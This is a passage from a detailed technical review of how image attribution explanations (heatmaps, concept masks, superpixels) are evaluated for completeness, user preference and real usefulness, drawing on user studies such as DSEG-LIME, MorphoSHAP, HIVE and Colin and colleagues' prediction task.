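If the model is right 90% of the time, random guessing is right 10% of the time, and predictions from the concepts are right 74% of the time, the score is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.8. The score describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, whereas additive completeness applies to a single picture.

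A set that lacks a single concept can score 0. Suppose the model outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Predicting the output from all but one of the concepts is then no better than guessing, so that set scores 0, while the full set scores 1.

Yeh and colleagues tested their method on artificial pictures containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. People looked at typical image patches for each concept and named the shape they had in common. With Yeh and colleagues' method, people found all five relevant shapes. With ACE, they agreed on the shape for an average of 4.6 of the five concepts but found only three of the relevant shapes. Only eight people tested each method, but the result shows that concepts can be easy to recognise and still leave out much of what determines the labels.

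Conversely, Yeh and colleagues note that a set of concepts may score highly even though the concepts make no sense to people. For example, treating every channel of a layer as a concept should recover almost all of the model's accuracy, but would be about as informative to a viewer as a single score for the whole picture.

The score is also weak because it depends on how many labels are correct, not on how often the rebuilt version agrees with the model. If both are right on 90% of the pictures but make different mistakes, the score is a perfect 1, even though they can disagree on up to 20% of the pictures. An engineer who wants to understand the model's mistakes would learn little from such concepts.

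The score also measures what the concepts can predict, not what the model uses. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) analyzes the case of one yes-or-no concept and one yes-or-no prediction, where the main part of the score depends only on how reliably the two occur together. If the model answers "cow" for exactly the pictures that contain grass, the concept "grass" gets the highest score, even if the model relies only on the cow.

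### What looks complete to a viewer

Viewers can see the photograph and the heatmap but not the model's computation, so whether an explanation seems complete depends on what they expect to matter. For the classifier in which the grass scored 0.40, most viewers would probably find nothing missing from an explanation that showed only the highest-scoring unit, a neat outline of the dog, even though it omits the grass. A heatmap that highlights a few stripes on a zebra may look incomplete even if the network needs only those stripes.

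Weiss Haddad and colleagues found a similar split. On ResNet50, the DIX method matched hand-drawn object outlines better than SLOC did, with an average overlap of 0.66 against 0.56, but SLOC did better on the faithfulness tests. They point out that the features a model relies on don't always cover the whole object.

A completeness rating may also partly measure whether people liked the explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated 30 explanations of how a different input would have changed a system's decision. These weren't image explanations. Explanations with high ratings for satisfaction also tended to get high ratings for completeness, trust and feasibility. The most satisfying ones were neither too simple nor too complex.

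A more complete explanation isn't always better for the viewer either. Covert and colleagues argue that a detailed explanation can overload people and give them a false sense of understanding, so a partial one may be more useful if they properly understand it.

### The explanation satisfaction scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. They measure it with eight statements, which users rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) after working with the system. In shortened form:

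1. I understand how the system works.
2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has enough detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. I know from it how to use the system.
6. It is useful for my goals.
7. I can see from it how accurate the system is.
8. I can judge from it when to trust the system and when not to.

The fourth statement measures how complete people judge an explanation to be. If a study finds that people who call an explanation complete also report more satisfaction on this scale, part of that correlation exists because the scale includes this statement.

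To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing. Agreement could range from −1 to 1, and they cite 0.50 as the minimum acceptable value. It was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.57 in a mixed group, but only 0.43 among people with doctorates and among people who called themselves researchers. They still consider this reasonably high agreement for a sample of that size. The statements also had good internal consistency (0.86 out of a maximum of 1), which means the answers tend to rise and fall together. This doesn't establish what the statements measure.

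In a second test, eight students and junior researchers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that was large but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Eight statements worth at most 5 points each can't total more than 40, so the volunteers may have used the nine-statement draft. The bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements, so the test can't show whether people using the scale would give a low score to an explanation that is fluent and detailed but wrong.

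This evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the scale is valid, but the scale has become common. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) both use all eight statements. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the later journal version, leaves out the statement about trust. It also warns that people may report feeling satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

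### Understanding, trust and performance

Hoffman and colleagues treat satisfaction as only one of several things to measure. Their hypothesis is that a good, satisfying explanation improves the user's mental model, meaning the user's own picture of how the system works. A better mental model should then lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Each step could fail, so each needs its own test:

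- **Understanding:** Users predict what the system will do in new cases and give their reasons, or explain the system in their own words so that researchers can compare their account with an expert's. Fel and colleagues' study of CRAFT, in which people guessed a network's answers, was a test of this kind.
- **Trust:** Researchers ask whether users trust the system and would follow its advice, and repeat the questions as users gain experience. A higher number isn't automatically better, because a user should distrust the system where it is unreliable.
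- **Performance:** Researchers measure how quickly and accurately the user and the system complete the task together.

Good performance doesn't always require good understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people controlled a simulated factory well despite a limited or incorrect understanding of it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People generally overestimate how well they understand how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell. The overestimate was larger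 for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

One possible cause is that people mistake knowing the parts of a system for knowing how they interact. An attribution could easily encourage this mistake, because scores for a head, a body and some grass are simple to read but don't show how the network combines the three. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism, partly because "How does this work?" can mean either. The first statement on the satisfaction scale has the same ambiguity.

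Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested the illusion with Shapley values. They showed people a table of loan requests with a model's predicted risk of default for each, and coloured each entry by its Shapley value. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

| Stage | Moderated | Online |
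|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered their ratings. The groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers on the eight prediction questions, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So they had learned something about the model, but much less than their earlier ratings suggested.

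The online group's ratings fell significantly only after participants saw their results, so that drop may partly reflect disappointment with a low score. In the moderated group, writing an explanation was enough to lower ratings significantly, as in the original experiments. The study used a table with seven clearly labelled features. Image heatmaps have no such labels, so they could leave even more room for error. If Chromik and colleagues had asked the online group for ratings only before and after showing the explanations, they would have recorded an improvement and missed the illusion.

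## Which attributions people rate more highly

Few studies of image attributions test understanding as carefully as Chromik and colleagues did. In most, participants only look at heatmaps and say which they prefer or how well they feel they understand the model. Their answers show what people like, but not whether anyone learned something true about the model. The table lists five studies that compared attributions built from different units.

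| Researchers' own method | Judges | Task | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation regions | 14 AI researchers | Rate one heatmap at a time | Squares |
| DSEG-LIME | 87 people, most of them crowd workers | Rank five explanations | Four kinds of superpixel |
| Explain Any Concept | 6 graduate students | Pick the best of eight | Seven other methods, most of them using superpixels |
| ShapBPT | 20 people | Rank four heatmaps | Rectangles, LIME, Grad-CAM |
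| MorphoSHAP | About 43 people | Pick the best one or two of four | Rectangles, ShapBPT, Grad-CAM |

The researchers' own method came first in all five, although activation regions beat squares on only two of three questions.

### Activation regions against squares

Cafagna and colleagues recruited 14 AI researchers from their own network, all of them familiar with explainable AI and 12 of them doctoral students. They avoided crowd workers because untrained people might judge the model's answer instead of the explanation.

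Each participant saw 40 randomly chosen pictures, each only once. Every picture came with a question ("What is the subject doing?"), the model's answer ("drinking") and a heatmap showing areas that supported the answer in blue and areas that opposed it in red. For each participant, half of the heatmaps used 11 activation regions and the other half used a grid of 12 squares. The study didn't include superpixels based on colour.

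Participants rated three statements, modelled on the work of Hoffman and colleagues, from 1 (total agreement) to 5 (total disagreement), so lower scores are better.

| Statement, in shortened form | Activation regions | Squares | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highlighted areas are detailed enough to show how the model produced the caption | 2.18 | 2.46 | 0.20 |
| I feel that I understand how the system makes its decisions | 2.32 | 2.51 | 0.13 |
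| The highlighted areas cover everything relevant to the caption | 2.50 | 2.48 | −0.01 |

The last column isn't from the paper. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the ratings, which was 1.4 to 1.5 points. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect. The median rating was 2 in all six cases.

People rated activation regions and squares nearly equal for completeness, although Cafagna and colleagues had expected activation regions to seem more complete. This is probably because KernelSHAP scored both kinds of unit and mostly highlighted the same places. A square that contains the glass and some of the table is just as complete, since it still covers the glass, but it is less detailed because the viewer can't tell which of the two mattered.

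The advantage in detail may come partly from shading as well as from the shape of the regions. The heatmaps for activation regions varied in colour within each region, following the strength of the activations, while each square had a single flat colour. That shading could make a heatmap look more detailed even if the outlines were no better. Separating the two effects would have required a third version, with activation regions in flat colours.

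Cafagna and colleagues don't report a significance test for these differences. Each method received 280 ratings per statement, but each person gave 40 of them, so the ratings aren't independent. A calculation that treats them as independent is only a rough guide. It puts the difference in detail at 2.3 times its standard error, just past the usual threshold of about 2, and the difference in satisfaction at 1.5 times, which could easily be chance.

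The groups were also uneven, with eight people in one and six in the other, so each method got more of its ratings from a different half of the pictures. If one half was easier to explain and its ratings were 0.5 points higher as a result, that alone would shift the difference between the methods by 0.07, a noticeable share of the 0.19 difference in satisfaction.

Participants often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.23. Some participants also said that wrong captions had affected their judgement, which recruiting experts was meant to prevent. To check this, Cafagna and colleagues compared the ratings with how closely each caption matched captions written by people, and found almost no correlation.

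So experts seem to find activation regions a little more detailed than squares, while the advantage in satisfaction is uncertain.

### Object masks against superpixels

The preference for object masks is much stronger. *DSEG-LIME* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024), an earlier version of *Beyond Pixels*, used standard LIME to explain each of 20 randomly chosen test pictures, with SAM's masks and four kinds of superpixel. The study recruited 59 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and 28 more from around the research group.

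For each picture, participants saw the original, the network's prediction and the five explanations in random order. They were asked to arrange the images that "best explain the concept", from 1 (least effective) to 5 (most effective). The concept was the predicted label, such as "airplane".

| Units | Average rank | Times ranked first | Deletion curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM masks | 4.16 | 1,042 | 1.25 |
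| Felzenszwalb | 3.25 | 253 | 1.45 |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 150 | 0.68 |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 205 | 0.76 |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 90 | 1.46 |

(The last column is from a separate test on all 50 of the paper's pictures, using a deletion curve that stops when the label changes.)

SAM's masks came first in 60% of the 1,740 rankings. Participants had to use each rank once per picture, so the five averages always add up to 15 and show only which explanations people preferred, not whether they found any of them good. Watershed came first more often than SLIC but had a lower average, because opinions about it varied the most.

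This is the cleanest comparison of units among the five studies because only the units changed. Knab and colleagues scored every type of unit with LIME and tuned the superpixel algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM. The highlighted areas were also similar in size, averaging 12% to 15% of the picture, so people weren't simply choosing the explanation that covered the most.

The reported p-values are at most $10^{-86}$, but they appear to have been calculated as if all 1,740 rankings were independent, although each person supplied 20. The lead is large enough to remain significant even if each person counts only once. The test statistic for SLIC doesn't match its p-value and is probably a misprint. A more serious limit is that the study used only 20 pictures of everyday things, so it can't show what people would prefer for a blood cell or a scanned invoice.

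Sun and colleagues found a similar preference for Explain Any Concept, with far fewer judges. They recruited six graduate students in relevant fields and trained them for about 15 minutes. The study used 200 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from COCO, each shown with eight explanations in shuffled order. For each photograph, three students each picked the explanation they found most understandable. Each student judged 100 photographs in about 45 minutes, or about 27 seconds per photograph.

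At least two of the three students agreed on 184 photographs, 92% of the total. If they had picked at random, this would have happened on only 34%, so their preferences clearly overlapped. The table shows how often they agreed on each method.

| Method | ImageNet | COCO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain Any Concept | 70 | 67 | 137 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 5 | 9 |
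| KernelSHAP | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| GradSHAP | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Feature ablation | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| LIME | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| GradSHAP, with pixels merged afterwards | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No agreement | 7 | 9 | 16 |

Explain Any Concept won 74.5% of the photographs on which the students agreed. The paper reports that the runner-up won only seven, but that is DeepLIFT's count for COCO alone. The vote recorded only first choices, so LIME could have been everyone's second choice and still have won just three photographs.

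Six of the seven competing methods used superpixels, so the students were mostly choosing between whole objects and fragments. For a photograph of a train, Explain Any Concept showed the train, while the others showed a few scattered pixels, a fragment or the entire picture. The scoring rules also differed, so the study can't show how much of the preference came from the masks. Together with Knab and colleagues' result, however, it is good evidence that people prefer object masks to superpixels when they see them side by side.

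### Shapes and colour trees

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP's heatmaps with those of ShapBPT, Grad-CAM and PartitionSHAP, which repeatedly halves a picture into smaller rectangles. They describe 43 participants from seven countries, with no entry requirements, though another passage in the paper puts the number at 42. Each participant inspected 20 pictures from a set of 150, with labels simplified for non-experts, such as "Schipperke (Dog)". The paper reports 976 trials, but 43 people inspecting 20 pictures each could have produced at most 860.

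Participants saw the original picture, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and picked one or two heatmaps in answer to the question "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" MorphoSHAP received 60.1%, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%. These figures add up to 99.9%, so they are probably shares of the picks that went to these three methods, with PartitionSHAP left out.

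Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that their shapes suit human perception far better than raw gradients or arbitrary superpixels. The study can't support the comparison with superpixels, because the choices didn't include SLIC or any other flat set of superpixels. It also didn't test MorphoSHAP's most distinctive feature, its descriptions in words, because participants judged only heatmaps.

Before choosing a favourite, participants did a guessing task. They saw one heatmap and a version of the picture showing only its most important area, then chose one of four labels for the object or answered "Not sure".

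| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

To make the comparison fair, all four methods revealed the same amount of each picture. But that amount was always the size of MorphoSHAP's top-scoring shape, so MorphoSHAP could show a complete shape while the others might show only part of an object. Grad-CAM still did at least as well as MorphoSHAP. If the 976 trials were split evenly, the two-point gap between them is smaller than its standard error.

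The statistical test showed that accuracy differed among the four methods. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this as evidence that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's guesses, but the test doesn't identify which methods differ, and MorphoSHAP didn't have the highest accuracy. They also say that it placed the lowest load on participants because it had the shortest median decision time, 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time were not significant.

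The paper calls the task "forward simulation", which normally means predicting what a model will do, but participants only had to recognise the object. A clear cut-out of a dog is easy to recognise whether or not the model used the dog.

Rashid and colleagues had earlier asked 20 people to rank heatmaps from ShapBPT, the tree of rectangles, LIME and Grad-CAM by how helpful they were, in a study they describe as small and preliminary. People preferred ShapBPT. This is compatible with the later result, since MorphoSHAP wasn't among the choices. But the two results show that a preference for one method means little unless we know what the alternatives were.

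### Examples instead of heatmaps

All five studies offered participants only different ways to highlight parts of a picture. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked more broadly which style of explanation people prefer, using Mechanical Turk to compare popular methods for images, text, audio and sensor data. According to a review that the NeurIPS conference published with the paper, there were about 500 participants and the target group was non-technical users.

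One of the styles was explanation by example, which supports a prediction by showing similar cases instead of scoring parts of the input. For a photograph labelled "dog", the viewer might see several training photographs that the network represents in a similar way. Jeyakumar and colleagues found that people preferred examples for images, audio and sensor data, but preferred LIME, which marks the important words, when the task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative.

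A marked word is easier to interpret than a tinted patch of a photograph, because the viewer can read the word but has to work out, for example, whether the patch's colour, texture or shape mattered. This may explain why people preferred LIME only for text, although the finding doesn't establish the reason.

The result suggests that people might prefer an explanation without a heatmap to even the most popular heatmap. But examples don't replace attributions. If every example shows a dog on a lawn, an engineer may suspect that the model relies on the grass, and would still have to hide the grass to find out how much it contributes.

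### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Some of the difference between these studies' results could come from how the researchers measured preference, so the results don't establish that object masks improve on superpixels by far more than activation regions improve on squares.

Ratings show how much better people think one kind of heatmap is, while rankings and votes show how consistently they prefer it. Cafagna and colleagues' participants rated one heatmap at a time. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would mean that a random rating for activation regions would be higher than a random rating for squares about 56% of the time. If the same people had seen both heatmaps side by side and all noticed the same slight improvement in detail, activation regions could have won almost every comparison.

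Ratings also give some idea of absolute quality, whereas the top-ranked option of five could be excellent or just the least bad. Average ratings between 2.18 and 2.51 mean that participants mildly agreed with the statements for both activation regions and squares.

Expertise does not seem to matter much. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that MorphoSHAP's advantage held across levels of education and machine learning experience, and both crowd workers and graduate students preferred object masks. But subgroups in a study of about 43 people are too small to rule out moderate differences. Experts might also disagree with laypeople on tasks where they know more, such as reading medical scans.

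Participants' ties to the researchers could also affect their ratings. Cafagna and colleagues recruited from their own network, and about a third of Knab and colleagues' participants came from around the research group. Even when the explanations are shuffled and unnamed, someone who knows the field could easily guess from their appearance that the grid comes from the old method and the neatly outlined region from the new one.

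### Clean outlines or insight into the model?

Participants in these studies may have been judging how well a heatmap outlines the object rather than how well it explains the model. Knab and colleagues asked which images best explain a concept such as "airplane". Participants could answer by picking the neatest cut-out of an airplane, without thinking about the network. Sun and colleagues asked for the most understandable explanation, which participants could choose in the same way.

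Prabhakaran and colleagues' instructions pushed participants even further in this direction by telling them to choose heatmaps that accurately identify the relevant pixels without being too broad. Participants couldn't know which pixels were relevant to the model, but they could see which pixels belonged to the dog. The label above the picture was "dog", which was the correct label but not necessarily the model's prediction.

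Researchers could help settle this by adding a control heatmap that outlines the labelled object without running the classifier. It would contain no information about the model but would look much like a good explanation from DSEG-LIME or Explain Any Concept. If people liked it as much as the real explanations, that would mean they prefer outlines. None of the five studies included such a heatmap.

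DSEG-LIME's explanations depend on the classifier. When Knab and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, the resulting explanations led to a different prediction in 38 of 50 pictures. But participants in the user study had no way to tell whether an explanation depended on the classifier.

The available evidence suggests that people's preferences don't closely follow faithfulness. In Knab and colleagues' results, the two kinds of unit people ranked highest, SAM's masks and Felzenszwalb, scored 1.25 and 1.45 on the deletion curve, where lower is better. SLIC (0.68) and Watershed (0.76) did much better. SAM did better on other tests, such as those on the larger set of pictures in *Beyond Pixels*. The three best superpixel algorithms scored almost the same on those tests. The highlighted area preserved the prediction in 37 of 50 pictures for both Felzenszwalb and SLIC and in 38 for Watershed,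 yet people ranked Watershed well below the other two.

Sun and colleagues' results show the same mismatch. LIME had the second-best insertion score on both collections of photographs, after Explain Any Concept, but the students almost never chose it. KernelSHAP scored much worse on insertion, yet the students chose it eight times, compared with three for LIME. Both counts are too small to show which of these two methods people prefer.

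The strongest sign comes from Cafagna and colleagues, whose statements did cover understanding the model. For the few pictures where activation regions and squares gave partly conflicting explanations, participants rated the heatmaps only slightly worse than the other heatmaps. Each participant saw only one of the two heatmaps, so they could not see the conflict.

People have some reason to prefer clean outlines, since participants in the HU-MCD study found it much easier to match concepts with clear outlines. But the same outline of a dog can have a faithful score or a misleading one, and a viewer can't tell which by looking at it.

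## Whether the explanations people prefer help them

Researchers test whether an explanation helps people by setting a task with a right answer and comparing people who have the explanation with people who don't. In one common task, people see a picture and the network's label for it, and decide whether the label is right. In a prediction task, they study some of the network's answers, then guess what it will answer for new pictures. They can also look for a false cue, something the network relies on but shouldn't, such as the snow behind a husky.

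Whether heatmaps help people depends heavily on the task. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that heatmaps often made no difference and sometimes did harm. They helped most consistently with finding false cues and rarely helped people classify pictures. The review mostly counted outcomes, so it shows where benefits occur but not how large they are. It also set no minimum standard for study quality.

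### Spotting errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, showed 320 lay people pictures with a ResNet-34 network's label and its confidence, and asked whether each label was right. One group got nothing more. Each of the others also got one of these aids:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the label the highest score
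- a heatmap from a separate network that finds the most noticeable object in a picture, without using the classifier
- the three training pictures with the same label that the classifier represents most similarly

Each person answered 40 questions, either on ImageNet as a whole or on its 120 dog breeds. Ten questions checked whether people were following the instructions, and the results come from the other 30.

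| Aid, besides the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar pictures were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the noticeable-object heatmap, and the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly. On dogs, no explanation beat the confidence score alone, and Extremal Perturbation and the similar pictures made people significantly worse.

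The noticeable-object heatmap, which contains no information about how the classifier chose its label, is close to the control that the preference studies lacked. People did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM.

The percentages look low partly because the label was wrong for two thirds of the pictures. Half of those were adversarial pictures, with tiny changes designed to fool the network. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 67% of the time, better than any group did on the dogs.

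Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered pictures to match how often easy and hard cases occur in practice. On ImageNet, people then scored 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 80.8%. So heatmaps may well help in ordinary use, but the noticeable-object heatmap also beat the rule by at least about six points. On dogs, the rule scored 81.1%, and only the people shown similar pictures did better, at 82.9%.

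The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 experts in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar pictures averaged 76.7%. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but these results don't suggest that expertise makes heatmaps more useful.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the labels so that participants had to rely on the explanations. With Grad-CAM heatmaps for bird photographs, participants believed 72.4% of the network's correct predictions and 67.2% of its wrong ones. For ImageNet pictures, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. The heatmaps were therefore little help in telling correct predictions from wrong ones. *HIVE* also concludes that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong, which goes a little too far because no group judged the predictions without explanations.

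In a harder version, participants saw four heatmaps for the same bird, one for each of four possible species, and tried to pick the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. In 53.6% of the cases where the network was wrong, they could still identify the species it had chosen. This makes sense because an attribution describes what affected the network's answer, and a wrong answer can still have a convincing heatmap.

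Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one, such as autonomous driving. Their ratings of their own understanding dropped slightly after they saw their results, much as in studies of the illusion of explanatory depth.

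### Predicting the network's answers

Fel and colleagues took the prediction task they used for CRAFT from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), which tested heatmaps with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the network's predictions and heatmaps, then guessed its predictions for seven new pictures without heatmaps. The heatmaps could therefore help only by teaching people something about the network.

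The husky-or-wolf network relied on the background. Half of the predictions shown were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. The leaf task used two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape, and the fox task used two species that a ResNet50 often confuses. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
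|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

(SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and Occlusion hides one patch at a time.)

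Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved accuracy on huskies and wolves. The plain gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on leaves, and none of the methods helped with the foxes.

The size of the units may explain part of this pattern. Grad-CAM scores a few large cells, which suits a large cue like a snowy background, while gradient maps score single pixels, which suits the veins and edges of a leaf. But the methods also differ in their scoring rules, and all five are within 2.4 points of each other on leaves.

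The leaf result is also a reason not to judge heatmaps by their looks. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients and Integrated Gradients after a pilot study because the maps seemed too noisy to be useful, but both methods helped on a different task.

Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the network used, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape or colour mattered. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. With only three tasks, however, that correlation could reflect almost any difference between the fox task and the other two.

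If they are right, a cleaner outline around the ear wouldn't help either. Concept directions should do better, since they are meant to show what the network detects, but CRAFT didn't help with the foxes. Its lead over Grad-CAM on the husky task doesn't isolate the effect of the units, because CRAFT also shows example crops and Fel and colleagues reused the Grad-CAM figure from the earlier experiment.

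### Finding false cues

The husky result fits the wider evidence that heatmaps can expose a false cue, but Müller's review also describes their limits. In two studies, participants who saw heatmaps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale but didn't fully reject it. In another, people who saw heatmaps couldn't always tell whether a network had used the photograph itself or a caption printed on it. Professional developers sometimes stopped looking after a few examples suggested a problem, so they could miss other problems.

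Whether an explanation helps people also depends on the attribution method. In one experiment, Grad-CAM helped people recognise that a network relied on an artefact, while people shown Integrated Gradients did no better than chance.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation might improve results only because it makes people pay more attention, so a fair test needs a placebo. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave some of their 796 participants random importance scores. Their experiment used tables of numbers, not images. Participants saw bar charts explaining two models that predict Airbnb prices, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They had to choose which model would be more accurate. The correct choice was always the New York model because the test listings came from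 New York.

When the listings had 27 features, people with SHAP scores chose correctly 69.5% of the time, and a placebo group with random scores did so 60.2% of the time. The benefit of SHAP was therefore 9.3 points over the placebo, compared with 19.5 points over a coin toss. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group just picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which would have been right in 6 of the 10 cases. With 19 features, that strategy would have been right in 5 of 10, and the placebo group indeed got 49.5%, against 52.6% for SHAP. Some real explanations did worse than the placebo. With 27 features, people who saw the coefficients of a simple linear model were right 46.7% of the time.

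The result doesn't carry over directly to images. Colin and colleagues used a heatmap made without the network as a placebo, and people who saw it did slightly worse on huskies than people who saw no heatmap. Extra attention therefore can't explain why Grad-CAM helped.

### Guessing what a region shows

Some researchers test explanations by revealing only the highlighted region and asking people what the picture shows, as in MorphoSHAP's guessing task. *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2024 study from TU Dresden, used a similar task. Participants read a word such as "lighthouse", then saw a picture with all but 5% blacked out and decided whether it matched the word.

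The visible part came from one of four sources: the places where earlier participants had looked, the areas they had drawn around, or Grad-CAM or XRAI explanations of a ResNet-152. The table shows the error rates of 24 people in the harder version of the test, where a wrong word always named something similar, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse.

| Source of the visible region | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
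|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| What people drew around | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

A region with clean edges can still be hard for people to recognise. XRAI, which builds its regions from superpixels, tended to select a single piece with clear edges, such as a table leg, a window or a dark computer screen. These are hard to identify without their surroundings. Grad-CAM's looser regions often included the dishes on a dining table, but tended to miss the tops of lighthouses.

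Overall, people made the fewest errors with the two human sources, which contain no information about the network. This suggests that the task measures whether enough of the object is visible, not how well people understand the network. The task can also penalise a good explanation. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful explanation will reveal grass, and the viewer won't guess "cow". The explanation will score badly even though it shows what an engineer needs to know.

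The Dresden researchers gave the same regions to the network. For objects, the correct label was among its top five predictions for 80% of the drawn regions but 35% of the gaze regions, although people found both easy. For indoor scenes, the network failed with every 5% region. As the regions grew, XRAI's became the best for indoor scenes, even though people had struggled most with its small regions. The unnatural black surroundings may explain some of the failures, but being recognisable to a person is clearly different from being sufficient for the network.

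Arguably, people can use an explanation only if they recognise what it highlights. Someone who mistakes a table leg for a door frame will draw the wrong conclusion about the network, even if the attribution score is accurate. By contrast, a text box around a printed code on a scanned document gives an engineer something definite to investigate.

This is a good reason to reject units that nobody can identify, but it doesn't show that the most recognisable units are the most useful. The guessing task is also harder than ordinary use, because engineers normally see the heatmap on top of the whole photograph, where they may easily recognise a fragment that would make no sense against a black background.

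### Whether ratings and automatic scores predict usefulness

People's ratings predict how well they recognise a region. When 32 of the Dresden participants rated how well each region depicted its label, from 1 to 10, XRAI's indoor regions got 4.5, while the other three sources got about 7. These ratings closely followed the errors people made in recognising the regions.

The evidence is mixed for tasks that depend on the network. Müller describes a study of networks that answer questions about pictures, in which highly rated heatmaps helped people and poorly rated ones hurt their performance. But another study found that well-placed, easily interpreted heatmaps could lead people to agree with the network whether or not it was right. A high rating alone therefore can't show whether an explanation is useful or merely persuasive.

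Automatic scores haven't been better at predicting whether explanations help people. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether people were more accurate when a heatmap matched a hand-drawn box around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dog images and Extremal Perturbation on both image sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between similar scores and people's confidence in a prediction.

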